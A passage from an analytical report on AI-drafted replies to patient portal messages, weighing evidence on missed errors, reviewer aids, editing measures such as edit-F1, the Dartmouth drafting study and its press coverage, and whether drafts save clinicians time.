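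The difference for missed escalation was 1.1 percentage points, and the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so one or two drafts could account for it. The checker was also unreliable. In a sample of 100 drafts, it identified 58% of the specific errors a physician had marked, and the physician had marked fewer than half of the errors it reported. These were errors in the drafts, and clinicians may have corrected some of them before sending. Still, we would expect this pattern if clinicians judge a draft mainly by what it contains.

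### How many errors would get through

Suppose an LLM writes 1,000 drafts and 70 of them (7%) contain a serious error. If clinicians start from every draft and miss two-thirds of the faulty ones, about 47 faulty drafts would reach patients.

This calculation is only illustrative, because the two rates come from different simulations. The 7% comes from physicians' severity ratings in the Boston simulation, and the two-thirds comes from primary care physicians reviewing other drafts with other errors. A serious error that reaches a patient also doesn't always cause harm, since the patient may question the advice, or get worse and call.

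The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of serious errors, and just as much on how often clinicians use the drafts. If 1% of drafts contained serious errors, about seven would reach patients. If clinicians instead used drafts at the Stanford rate, they would start from about 84 of the 1,000, and about four serious errors would reach patients.

Low use therefore protects patients at the moment, and better drafts could weaken that protection. Suppose a new model cuts the rate of serious errors from 7% to 2%, and clinicians respond by using 60% of the drafts instead of 8%. If they still miss two-thirds of the errors, about eight would now get through, twice as many as before. They might miss more than two-thirds, because errors would be rarer. A hospital that adopts a better model could send more faulty drafts than it did with the old one, even though each draft is safer. (The clinicians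 would also be writing fewer replies of their own, and some of those would have contained mistakes.)

### Clinicians' own mistakes

Defenders of drafting can reasonably reply that clinicians also make errors when they write without AI. In the cataract study, answers that doctors wrote unaided received twice as many harmful ratings as the drafts they edited. In the Spanish simulation, physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, even though the assistant was sometimes wrong. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary of a simulated patient record above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, and one of the clinicians' summaries had a significant omission.

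Reviewers don't have to catch every error for patients to be better off, as long as drafts help clinicians avoid more mistakes than they introduce. Whether they do depends on how often the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below what they achieved alone. Drafts on routine questions about surgery are usually right, but drafts about a particular patient, written from part of the chart, are wrong more often. An unaided clinician who knows the patient has the greatest advantage in those cases.

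An error in an AI drafting tool can reach more patients than one clinician's error. A physician who is behind on vaccine guidance gives the old advice only to their own patients, but a tool with the old guidance would give the same faulty draft to every department that uses it. Biro and colleagues' results suggest that most reviewers would not correct it. The ophthalmologists noticed that drafts made their answers more alike, and some welcomed this because patients heard the same thing from every doctor, but that consistency would also spread a mistake. A hospital comparing drafts with unaided replies would have to count how many patients each mistake reaches as well as how many mistakes there are.

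### Aids for the reviewer

Danielle Bitterman, a researcher on the Boston simulation, said in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* that keeping a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution". Designers have proposed several ways to improve review, but the evidence for them is uneven.

**Highlighting doubtful claims** has support from a randomised trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three LLMs from different families produced the scores. These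 physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. This gain is about half the loss in the 2025 trial, which used a different model and different participants.

Two things could make the lights less useful for messages. Models can share a blind spot, as they did over the PSA interval at the Mayo Clinic, so a light based on several models might be green despite an error. LLM checkers also struggle with omissions. Fox and colleagues took correct clinical notes of consultations, removed a fact from some and added or altered a statement in others, and tested eight versions of a checker on them. The checkers scored the flawed note below its correct version 79–94% of the time when a statement had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact had been removed (guessing would achieve 50%).

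The checkers improved when the researchers had them list every fact from the consultation and look for each one in the note. Even then, the better method flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6% of the correct notes. Omissions in portal messages would probably be harder to catch, because there is no transcript from which to list everything the reply should contain.

Software can instead list possible omissions and let the reviewer judge them. The *OmitEHR* tool does this for AI-written summaries of hospital stays. In a test on 25 summaries, at least one of two clinicians considered 56% of its 250 suggestions to be meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 28% (*OmitEHR*, 2026). This shows that the list is often worth reading, but the test didn't measure whether reviewers who have it send safer text. Ten suggestions per document would also be far too many for a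 three-sentence reply about a refill.

**Links to the chart** would let a reviewer click on a claim, such as a dose or a date, and see the entry it came from. The argument for them is indirect but fairly strong. Links make output easier to verify, and people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Links would help most with fabrications, because an invented medication would have no entry to link to. They would not help in a case like the child with ketoacidosis, where the draft was dangerous because of what it failed to recognise. A reviewer might also be reassured by the presence of a link and never click on it.

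The model's explanations seem less promising than links. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases unaided or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the unaided group. But when GPT-4 was wrong, they still gave its diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (25–31%). Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the wrong top answer in 63–80% of such cases. They may have trusted the list because it looks like careful clinical reasoning.

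**Required checks** would make the reviewer do something before sending, such as confirming that they have considered whether the symptoms are urgent. The aim is to catch omissions, which a clinician can spot only by asking what else the patient needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the interface and with how accountable people are, so a well-placed check could plausibly help. The usual danger is that staff learn to click through it. Sharma and colleagues suggest requiring doctors to justify their edits, which could backfire by making it easier to leave the draft alone. Asking for a reason when a clinician accepts a draft about new symptoms unchanged would be more sensible.

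**Planted test errors** would make the method of Biro and colleagues routine. The hospital would occasionally put a draft with a known error into a clinician's inbox, and the software would stop it from being sent. This would let the hospital measure its own miss rate and make errors common enough for reviewers to keep looking for them. More frequent errors may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan received bad advice in half their cases and it still lowered their scores. But they had no way of finding out during the exercise which advice was bad, and with planted errors the hospital can immediately show clinicians what they missed. The software would need to be very reliable, because a failure would send a deliberately wrong answer to a real patient.

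## How much do clinicians have to change?

Clinicians rarely send a draft unchanged, and in the live pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed, nearly every draft needed editing. Some edits correct errors, but many change drafts that are already accurate. The editing load is how much a clinician must add and delete to turn a draft into the message they want to send. If it is heavy, the clinician may be better off writing the message from scratch.

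### Counting changed words

The simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the sent reply. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians made 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements in 200 visit notes that software had drafted from recorded consultations.

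Other researchers measure word overlap between the draft and the sent reply with ROUGE and BLEU, which computer scientists developed to score machine-written summaries and translations, respectively. ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 are the versions that compare single words. If the sent reply is the reference text, ROUGE-1 is the share of the reply's words that were already in the draft. BLEU-1 is the share of the draft's words that also appear in the reply, with a penalty if the draft is shorter.

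These measures don't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Suppose a draft reads "Please do not take the tablets with food" and the clinician deletes "do not". The edit distance is two words, ROUGE-1 is 6/6 = 1.00 and BLEU-1 is 6/8 = 0.75. By all these measures the clinician has changed little, but the patient now gets the opposite advice. A clinician who rewords a whole paragraph without changing its meaning would appear to have changed far more.

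### The edit-F1 score

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that compares a draft with a clinician's reply by meaning instead of wording. The clinician must have written the reply to the same message without seeing the draft.

Software first splits the clinician's reply into sentences. For each one, a small LLM trained for the purpose (the "judge") looks for content in the draft that the clinician would not have to rewrite to get the same meaning. If it finds some, that is an expected match (EM). If it finds none, the clinician would have to write the sentence, which is an expected addition (EA). The software then removes the matched text from the draft and counts the sentences left over as expected deletions (ED). The score combines the three counts:

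- Precision = EM / (EM + ED), the share of the draft that can stay.
- Recall = EM / (EM + EA), the share of the clinician's reply that is already in the draft.
- Edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a draft has ten sentences and the clinician wants to send four, two of which are already in the draft. That makes two matches, eight deletions and two additions. Precision is 2/10 = 0.20, recall is 2/4 = 0.50, and edit-F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a long draft can't score well just by including everything the clinician might want.

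Seegmiller and colleagues read the score as the fraction of editing that a draft saves, assuming that deleting a sentence takes as much effort as adding one. In the example, the clinician makes ten changes. If nothing in the draft had been useful, they would have made 14, deleting all ten of its sentences and writing all four in the final message. The draft saves four of those 14 changes, or 0.29, the same as the score.

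However, clinicians using Epic's tool can start with a blank reply instead of editing a useless draft. In this example, they would then write four sentences and delete none. Using the draft saves them from writing two of those sentences but requires them to delete eight others, so it reduces the work only if deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one. That may well be true when the unwanted sentences are together and the clinician can delete them all at once, but it is less likely when the clinician has to read each one and decide whether to keep it.

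The judge seems accurate enough for this purpose, since it agreed with human annotators on 96% of 50 test cases about whether a sentence had a match. For example, it should count "I'm sorry you've been feeling nauseous" as a match for a sentence expressing sympathy about new symptoms. But the score weights every sentence equally, so leaving out good wishes lowers the score as much as leaving out an instruction to go to the emergency department.

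### What the Dartmouth study found

Seegmiller and colleagues began with 610,000 portal messages sent between January 2020 and September 2024 in a rural academic health system. They matched patients' messages with clinicians' written replies to get 146,000 primary care conversations involving 10,105 patients. They set aside 144,000 for training models and drew their test messages from the rest. Each test message came with a summary of the patient's chart covering age range, sex, active problems, recent visits and medications.

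The researchers interviewed primary care doctors and nurses and labelled real replies sentence by sentence to describe what a good reply contains. They identified eight themes: empathy, questions about symptoms, questions about medication, medical assessment, medical planning, logistics, care coordination and contingency planning (what to do if things get worse). A second version of edit-F1 measures only whether the draft and the reply cover the same themes.

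The researchers tested six models. Three were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers: Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Aloe 8B, a medical version of Llama. The others were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

They tried five ways of getting drafts from the small models:

- a plain instruction to reply as the patient's doctor
- a prompt that also described the eight themes
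- a prompt with five similar past messages and the replies clinicians had sent
- further training on all 144,000 past conversations
- a method they call TADPOLE, which continues that training with pairs of replies, one with a theme added and one with it removed, so that the model learns to prefer the fuller reply

The three test sets differed in who wrote the replies that served as the standard. The scores below are averages for the three small models.

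| Test messages | Who wrote the standard replies | Edit-F1 with plain instruction | Edit-F1 with best adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 real messages | Four nurses, asked what they would write with unlimited time | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 partly synthetic messages | A primary care physician, asked the same | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 300 real messages | 196 clinicians, in replies they had actually sent | 0.10 | 0.15 |

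The best individual scores were 0.26, for Gemini with the theme prompt, and 0.25, for Qwen with a version of TADPOLE. Both come from the 100 partly synthetic messages, where scores were highest. The researchers kept real patients' messages on their own secure server, so they tested the three larger models only on the partly synthetic set. They tried only the first two prompts with those models. On replies that clinicians had actually sent, small models with the plain instruction had a precision of 0.06, which means a clinician could have kept roughly one sentence in 17.

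Drafts often failed to ask questions. With the plain instruction, the small models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of replies, averaged over the three test sets. The clinicians' rate was 79% in replies to partly synthetic messages and 23% in the nurses' replies, but both groups had unlimited time and a separate text box for each theme, including one for questions about symptoms. Busy clinicians asked about symptoms in only 5% of the replies they sent in practice, not much more often than the models.

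The models differed from clinicians more consistently in how much medical explanation they gave. Small models with the plain instruction gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians. Much of what clinicians delete would therefore be explanations and advice they had not intended to give.

A low score also partly reflects disagreement among clinicians. One physician and two nurses each answered the same 40 messages, and the researchers scored each person's reply as if it were a draft for each of the others. The average score was 0.24. When one patient reported weakness, one clinician asked where it was and whether the patient had checked their blood pressure, while another asked about fever, weight loss and blood in bowel movements. Both told the patient to book an appointment, and both replies seem reasonable, but turning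 one into the other would take a lot of editing.

Gemini's edit-F1 of 0.26 doesn't mean that it drafts as well as a colleague. Clinicians had about equal precision (0.26) and recall (0.25), while Gemini had lower precision (0.20) and higher recall (0.43), so its drafts contained more of what the clinician wanted but also more that they would have to remove. A colleague's reply is also likely to be safe even when it differs from the clinician's, but edit-F1 doesn't measure whether Gemini's was.

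The comparison suggests that better models alone won't raise the score much. A newer model might know more medicine than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could not predict which of several reasonable replies a particular clinician would choose.

### How the press read it

The study made news in July 2026 as evidence that drafts waste doctors' time. Dartmouth reported in its release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than writing their own replies. Shryock (2026) wrote in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that drafts often create more editing work than they save. JUCM made a stronger claim in its headline, *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages*.

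The study estimated edits by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. No clinician rewrote a draft, and nobody timed any editing. Dartmouth's health system did not allow the models on live messages, and the college lists the time doctors actually spend editing as a subject for future work. The release and some of the coverage refer to drafts from the portal's own AI, but the paper reports results only for the six models. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reported more cautiously that drafts may not consistently reduce the burden and could in some cases add to it.

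The researchers applied their training system, TADPOLE, only to the three small models, and nobody sent any of the drafts. Some of the coverage was too optimistic. Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* reported that the system had improved messages sent through six AI platforms and could save physicians an hour or two a day, an estimate by Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author.

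Dartmouth also announced that adapting AI to individual physicians can improve accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%. The 33% is the improvement from theme-based adaptation over the plain instruction, and the 26% is Gemini's edit-F1 score. Neither figure comes from adapting a model to an individual physician. Burdick guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it, and the best drafts in the study needed far more editing than that.

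### Edits in live use

Two live studies from 2024 or earlier recorded what clinicians did with real drafts. Afshar and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-4 drafts in primary care, dermatology, oncology and psychiatry, starting with 27 physicians and adding 17 nurses later. According to the systematic review by Hu and colleagues, staff used 17.5% of drafts overall and 35.8% in the later period, but used only 2.6% with little or no editing.

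The meaning of that last figure depends on its denominator. If it is a share of all drafts, as the wording suggests, staff made more than minimal edits to about six of every seven drafts they used, and the rest of the 97.4% were drafts they ignored. After the hospital rewrote its prompts, physicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but did not use more drafts.

Clinicians view drafts much more favourably when they only have to judge them. In the Boston simulation, physicians rated GPT-4's drafts acceptable without edits 58% of the time. But the patients were simulated, and physicians may accept wording in a survey that they would change before sending it under their own name.

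The other live study took place at a Dutch academic hospital in Groningen, where 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies between March and June 2024. GPT-4 wrote the drafts in Dutch inside Epic's software. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that clinicians began from the draft in 529 replies (58%). In 227 of those, or about a quarter of all replies, the BLEU-1 score was at least 0.1, which the researchers took to mean that the clinician had kept at least a tenth of the wording. They describe these replies as using a "large part" of the text, which is generous for a threshold of one-tenth.

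The two overlap scores in this study are hard to reconcile. For the other 302 replies that began from a draft, the median ROUGE-1 score was 0.58 and the median BLEU-1 score was 0.01. Both scores count the same matching words and divide by the length of one text or the other. The drafts and replies had median lengths of 50 and 37 words, so the two scores should have been fairly close. The software may have counted runs of several words for BLEU, which would make the threshold stricter than it sounds. Replies written from scratch scored only 0.16 on ROUGE-1, so clinicians probably reused more of those 302 drafts than one would conclude from the BLEU scores.

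The study's figure for "words adjusted", 18% for the 227 replies that kept more of the draft, measures only the difference in length between the draft and the reply. If a clinician replaced every word with another, the figure would be 0%.

Specialties varied widely, although all of them used the same prompts. Neurologists began from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%. How often clinicians began from a draft was also a poor guide to how much of it they kept. Gynaecologists began from the draft in 69% of replies but kept a tenth or more of it in only 27% of those replies. Nephrologists (kidney specialists) began from it in 44% and kept that much in 67% of those, though this comes from just 30 drafts. A hospital that tracked only its utilisation rate would conclude that the tool was working better in gynaecology than in nephrology.

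Clinicians who kept more of the draft sent replies with a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies they wrote from scratch. They may have left in sentences they would not have bothered to write, and patients may or may not welcome the extra text.

Clinicians change much less of AI-drafted visit notes than of drafted messages. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 notes and left 15% of the notes unedited. A visit note mostly records what the doctor and patient have already said. A reply to a portal message usually has to include a decision the clinician has not yet made when the model writes the draft, so more of the draft will need to change.

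### What the edits are for

In one exchange from Groningen, the clinician made several kinds of edit to the draft. A patient asked about sending a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft confirmed that the virus can remain in stool for up to three weeks after symptoms and advised waiting that long. The clinician advised waiting four weeks, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the bowel) and explained that a high result might lead to further cultures. They also began by sympathising with the patient and ended by wishing them a quick recovery.

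The change from three weeks to four is a correction, or at least a different clinical judgement. Corrections are the edits that matter most for safety, and they can replace a draft's whole approach. Dartmouth's release describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet while getting used to the medication. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

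Naming the test and its next step adds local detail, meaning facts about this patient, this clinic and what will happen next. These details are often simple, such as which clinic has appointments or who will call the patient, but they take a lot of time in total. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of which edits were associated with the most time. Messages that involved clinical interpretation took the longest each, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took more time overall.

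This suggests that hospitals could reduce editing most safely by having software look up appointment slots and clinic rules and add them to the prompt. That would spare clinicians many small edits without taking a medical decision away from them. Interpreting a result requires the clinician's judgement, so hospitals should probably not try to remove much of that work, even though messages that interpret results take longest.

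Other edits put the message into the clinician's own voice. In *When AI Writes Back*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 physicians at the University of California, Irvine, who were using Epic's drafting tool in 2024. Several stressed that the final message had to reflect their judgement and match what they would have written themselves. One said the reply goes out "in my name" even if someone else wrote it. But another compared drafts to replies by a nurse or trainee that a physician signs off, and doctors don't usually rewrite those to sound like themselves. Clinicians could leave more of the wording alone if they were comfortable treating drafts the same way.

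Clinicians edit visit notes for some of the same reasons. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they said they edit to keep the record accurate, add the precision their specialty needs, meet legal and billing standards, and make the notes more professional. One specialist prescribes a drug for overactive bladder, but the AI's note made it look as if they were giving it, inappropriately, for recurrent infections. Changing a few words there prevents a serious misunderstanding, so a review can be valuable even when the edit distance is small.

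Clinicians may leave a draft unchanged because it is good or because they missed its errors, as often happened in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. Light editing is therefore not evidence that the drafts are safe.

### Adapting drafts to individual clinicians

Seegmiller and colleagues argue that models need to adapt to each clinician because clinicians disagree so much about what to write. There is good evidence that preferences differ. In the study of visit notes, individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals at a New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. Physicians there preferred concise drafts in neutral language, while support staff preferred a warmer tone, and the researchers suggested tailoring the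 tone to the user's profession, according to TechTarget. More staff, especially physicians, used the drafts after the health system refined its prompts.

A hospital could start with separate prompts for each role or specialty, which need no new model training. It could also show the model a few of the clinician's own past replies to similar messages, or train a model further on that person's replies. The Dartmouth study tested versions of these methods, but with examples from the whole health system. The gains were modest and inconsistent. The theme prompt raised Gemini's edit-F1 from 0.23 to 0.26 but lowered Claude's from 0.25 to 0.22, even though it made Claude's drafts cover the right themes more often.

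Training on past replies can teach a model to repeat clinicians' omissions. After this training, the small models wrote more concise drafts, and precision on the nurses' test set rose from 0.07 to 0.15. But they still asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts and included a contingency plan in 2%. The clinicians whose replies they had learned from rarely did either. Edit-F1 treats the clinician's reply as the right answer, so a model can score better by leaving out the same warnings that a hurried clinician leaves out. A model trained on one person's replies would copy that person's omissions and out-of-date advice even more closely.

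TADPOLE was an attempt to avoid this. It raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 29% and with contingency plans to 25%, but scored slightly lower than ordinary training (0.14 against 0.15) on replies that clinicians had sent. The researchers suspect that themes drawn from ideal replies fit hurried ones less well. A hospital that wants drafts to be more thorough than its clinicians' usual replies may therefore have to accept more editing.

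Clinicians also disagree about whether some content belongs in a reply. Some clinicians Seegmiller and colleagues consulted thought that contingency plans burden patients more than they help. If software left the plans out for those clinicians, a patient's chance of getting a warning would depend on which clinician replied. It seems better to adapt length, greeting and tone to each clinician but keep the rules about warnings the same across a department. For the themes clinicians disagree about most, Seegmiller and colleagues suggest prompting the clinician to consider the theme without drafting the text, which would leave clinicians more to write but less to delete.

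Drafts in a clinician's own style could also be harder to review. A stiff or overlong sentence reminds clinicians that they didn't write the draft. If it sounds like them, they may read it as something they have already thought through. None of the studies described here tested this. A hospital that introduces personalised drafts could test it by planting the same errors in personalised and standard drafts and comparing how many of the errors clinicians catch in each.

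## Do drafts save clinicians time?

In live use, drafts have saved clinicians a few seconds per message at best, although many clinicians feel less burdened when they have them. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern across the studies they reviewed. Headlines about time savings are easy to misread because researchers have measured four different things:

- **Work per message** is the time a clinician spends reading a message and writing the reply.
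- **Turnaround time** is how long the patient waits for that reply.
- **After-hours work** is the messaging that staff do in the evening, at weekends or on days off.
- **Perceived burden** is how demanding or tiring clinicians find the work, which researchers measure with surveys.

A draft can shorten a patient's wait while adding to a physician's after-hours work. If a physician at home sees a good draft at 9 p.m. and sends it instead of writing a reply at 8 a.m., the patient waits eleven hours less. The physician may do the same two minutes of work, but now does it in the evening.

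### Work per message

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 primary care and gastroenterology clinicians at Stanford. They compared a five-week pilot in July and August 2023, when GPT-4 drafted replies, with the five weeks before it. Clinicians averaged 260 seconds per reply before the pilot and 268 seconds during it. Among the 138 who replied to messages in both periods, reply time rose by an average of 12 seconds, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from about 6 seconds faster to 29 seconds slower, so a large average saving is unlikely.

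However, drafts could have saved time on the replies that used them without noticeably changing the average, because there were so few of these replies. Clinicians began from the draft in only about 11% of the replies they sent. The study's utilisation rate is higher, at 20%, because it averages individual clinicians' rates, and clinicians who sent many replies tended to use drafts less. It also counts only replies for which a draft was available. A quarter of replies had no draft, mostly because the pilot excluded messages with attachments, messages in other languages and messages sent by someone on the patient's behalf. If each reply that began from a draft had taken 45 seconds less, the average across all replies would have fallen by about five seconds, which the study was too small to detect.

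In a stronger study at UC San Diego in 2023, Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and also tracked 70 colleagues who did not take part. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance. In the group that received drafts first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds and median writing time fell from 70 to 65 seconds by the second three-week period, so the time saved writing was spent reading. The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% reduction in time and could have missed a smaller one.

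The Dutch clinicians in Groningen made almost the same trade-off in 2024. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared replies written from scratch with replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft. With a draft, clinicians took longer to start (a median of 53 seconds against 34) and less time to write (74 against 88). The median totals were 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When clinicians started from a draft but kept less than a tenth of it, the median total was 171 seconds.

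The comparison in Groningen may also make the drafts look better than they are. Clinicians who chose a blank reply had the draft on their screen too, so any time they spent looking at it before rejecting it counts as time spent on the blank reply.

Drafts seem to save support staff more time than clinicians. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports a pilot of GPT-4 drafts with 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 outpatient specialties, from August 2023 to July 2024. They used 38% of the drafts on average. Using a draft saved support staff 23 seconds per message and clinicians 3 seconds. At those rates, a scheduler who answered 60 messages a day from drafts would save 23 minutes, while a physician who answered 20 would save one minute. Epic reports a similarly small saving for clinicians at Memorial Hermann, nine seconds per test-result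 comment. Over 55,000 comments, that would total about 138 hours across the health system.

The NYU study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, is often cited as showing that drafts shorten turnaround time by 6.76%. The median was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without, a difference of 24 seconds, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. These times are far too short to be the patient's whole wait, so "turnaround" here means something closer to work per message. The 75 health professionals started from the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they were shown one.

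Those 24 seconds could easily be lost, because the system wrote a draft for every message and 80% of messages received no reply. Many of those were presumably thank-you notes or matters that staff settled by telephone. Suppose 100 messages arrive and staff reply to 20, starting four of those replies from the draft. They save 96 seconds, but spending one second looking at each of the other 96 drafts would cancel the saving. The NYU researchers recommend drafting only the replies that staff are likely to send, which would avoid this problem.

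Hospitals should compare these times only within a single study. They all come from EHR time stamps, which don't show whether a clinician was thinking about a reply or taking a phone call. At Stanford and UC San Diego, the clock started when the clinician last opened the message, so earlier readings didn't count. The Stanford researchers discarded reading or writing times above 50 minutes, while those in Groningen discarded reading times above ten minutes and writing times above six. These two rules would give quite different averages for the same day's work.

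### Turnaround time at Columbia

The largest study comes from Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York and appeared in JAMA Network Open in 2026. It covered 983,154 first replies that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. The medical center introduced Epic's drafting tool across the organisation in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that turnaround time was 8.6% longer after the rollout, but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

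These two results led to opposite headlines. Yesil wrote that drafts don't always save time, while Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, emphasized the improvement. Both results can be true because the 8.6% covers all replies and the 29.5% covers only replies that used a draft.

Average turnaround time rose 8.6% after the rollout. If clinicians used drafts for 20% of replies, about the rate at Stanford and NYU, and those replies were 29.5% faster than the others sent in the same months, patients would have waited about 19% less than before for drafted replies and about 15% longer for the other 80%.

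Drafts are unlikely to have caused differences this large by changing how long clinicians spend reading and typing. At Emory, the average request stayed open for 2.54 days, or about 61 hours. If messages at Columbia waited about as long, 29.5% of the wait would be 18 hours and 8.6% would be five hours, but answering a message takes minutes. Patients wait mostly for someone to open the message, or for a test result or a colleague's opinion. The differences at Columbia must therefore come mainly from which messages clinicians answered with drafts and when they answered them.

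### Why drafted replies might be faster anyway

Clinicians choose when to use a draft, and they probably use one for messages they could have answered quickly anyway. Suppose a clinic receives 100 messages, and drafts make no difference to how soon anyone replies. Half the messages are simple and get a reply after 15 hours, and the other half are difficult and get one after 25 hours. Staff use drafts for 20 of the simple messages.

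The 20 drafted replies still take an average of 15 hours. The other 80 include 30 simple messages and all 50 difficult ones, so they average 21.25 hours. The drafted replies look 29% faster, almost exactly the figure from Columbia, although no patient received a reply sooner. If turnaround times also rose by 8.6% across the clinic for an unrelated reason, the data would match both of Columbia's results.

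There is some evidence that clinicians choose in this way. At Stanford, as described above, the drafts that clinicians used averaged fewer than half as many errors as the ones they discarded. One physician at UC San Diego told Tai-Seale and colleagues that they used drafts most when covering for other clinicians, because they didn't know the patients as well and didn't need to customise the message as much. A physician in that position is also less likely to notice that a draft is wrong for the patient. Differences between clinicians matter too, since those who answer messages promptly may be quicker to take up a new tool, and their replies would be faster with or without it.

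Researchers can partly adjust for this by comparing messages of the same category or replies by the same clinician, but two messages about test results can still differ greatly in difficulty. One might need only confirmation that a result is normal, while the other needs a call to a specialist.

I think selection probably explains much of the 29.5%, but drafts may have contributed. A clinician who opens a message between appointments and finds a usable draft might send it immediately instead of leaving the message until the end of the day. The patient would benefit from the faster reply even if the draft saved the clinician no work.

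The 8.6% increase is just as hard to interpret. Yesil suggests that the software added supervisory steps without replacing existing habits, but a few extra seconds of reading per message can't by themselves add hours to a patient's wait. Drafts could still have slowed replies if clinicians began answering the messages with good drafts first and left the harder ones for longer. The increase may also have nothing to do with drafts. Patients were sending more messages every year, and the six months after the rollout, December to May, included the winter holidays and the respiratory virus season, while the period before it covered 21 months.

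### After-hours work

Hospitals often hope that drafts will reduce the number of messages clinicians answer at home. At Columbia, the share of replies sent after hours changed by 0.61 percentage points overall, which was not statistically significant.

Yesil reports that the link between drafts and after-hours replies depended on when the message arrived. Using a draft was associated with a fall of 3.67 percentage points in after-hours replies to daytime questions about test results, and a rise of 4.52 points for messages that arrived outside working hours. Yesil's explanation is that a draft makes it easier both to clear a question before leaving work and to answer a late one from home.

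This explanation fits the shorter turnaround times, since a patient who writes in the evening doesn't have to wait overnight if the clinician replies that evening. Patients may therefore have received faster replies partly because clinicians worked in their own time. Selection could also produce the pattern, because clinicians answering messages at 10 p.m. may be tired and more willing to accept a draft.

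These findings are less certain than the turnaround results. They changed when the researchers used other definitions of working hours, which is a serious problem in a hospital where many clinicians work part-time or in shifts. A share of replies is also an imperfect measure of work, because ten two-line replies sent at night count for more than one reply that took half an hour.

### What a randomised trial would need to show

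Of these live studies, only the UC San Diego study assigned drafts at random, and it lasted six weeks and used a 2023 system. In a new trial, software could decide at random, for each message, whether the clinician sees a draft. The researchers would then compare all the messages that had a draft, including those where the clinician ignored it, with all those that didn't. Clinicians could still favor the easy drafts, but this would no longer distort the comparison because both groups would have a similar mix of easy and difficult messages.

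In a trial that randomises messages, clinicians might answer those with drafts first, leaving the others to wait longer. The trial would then show a faster turnaround that would disappear once every message had a draft. Randomising whole clinics would avoid this problem. It would also capture the time staff spend on drafts for messages that need no reply, as long as researchers measure total inbox time and not just time per reply.

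Because the times at Stanford varied so much, such a trial would need about 250 clinicians in each group to detect a saving of 26 seconds (a tenth of the average reply time) if it ran as long as the Stanford study. A longer trial could use fewer. To count as a success, the trial would need to show that clinicians spent less time on their inboxes in total, that they didn't move the work to the evening, and that serious errors in their replies did not increase.

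### Letters and discharge documents

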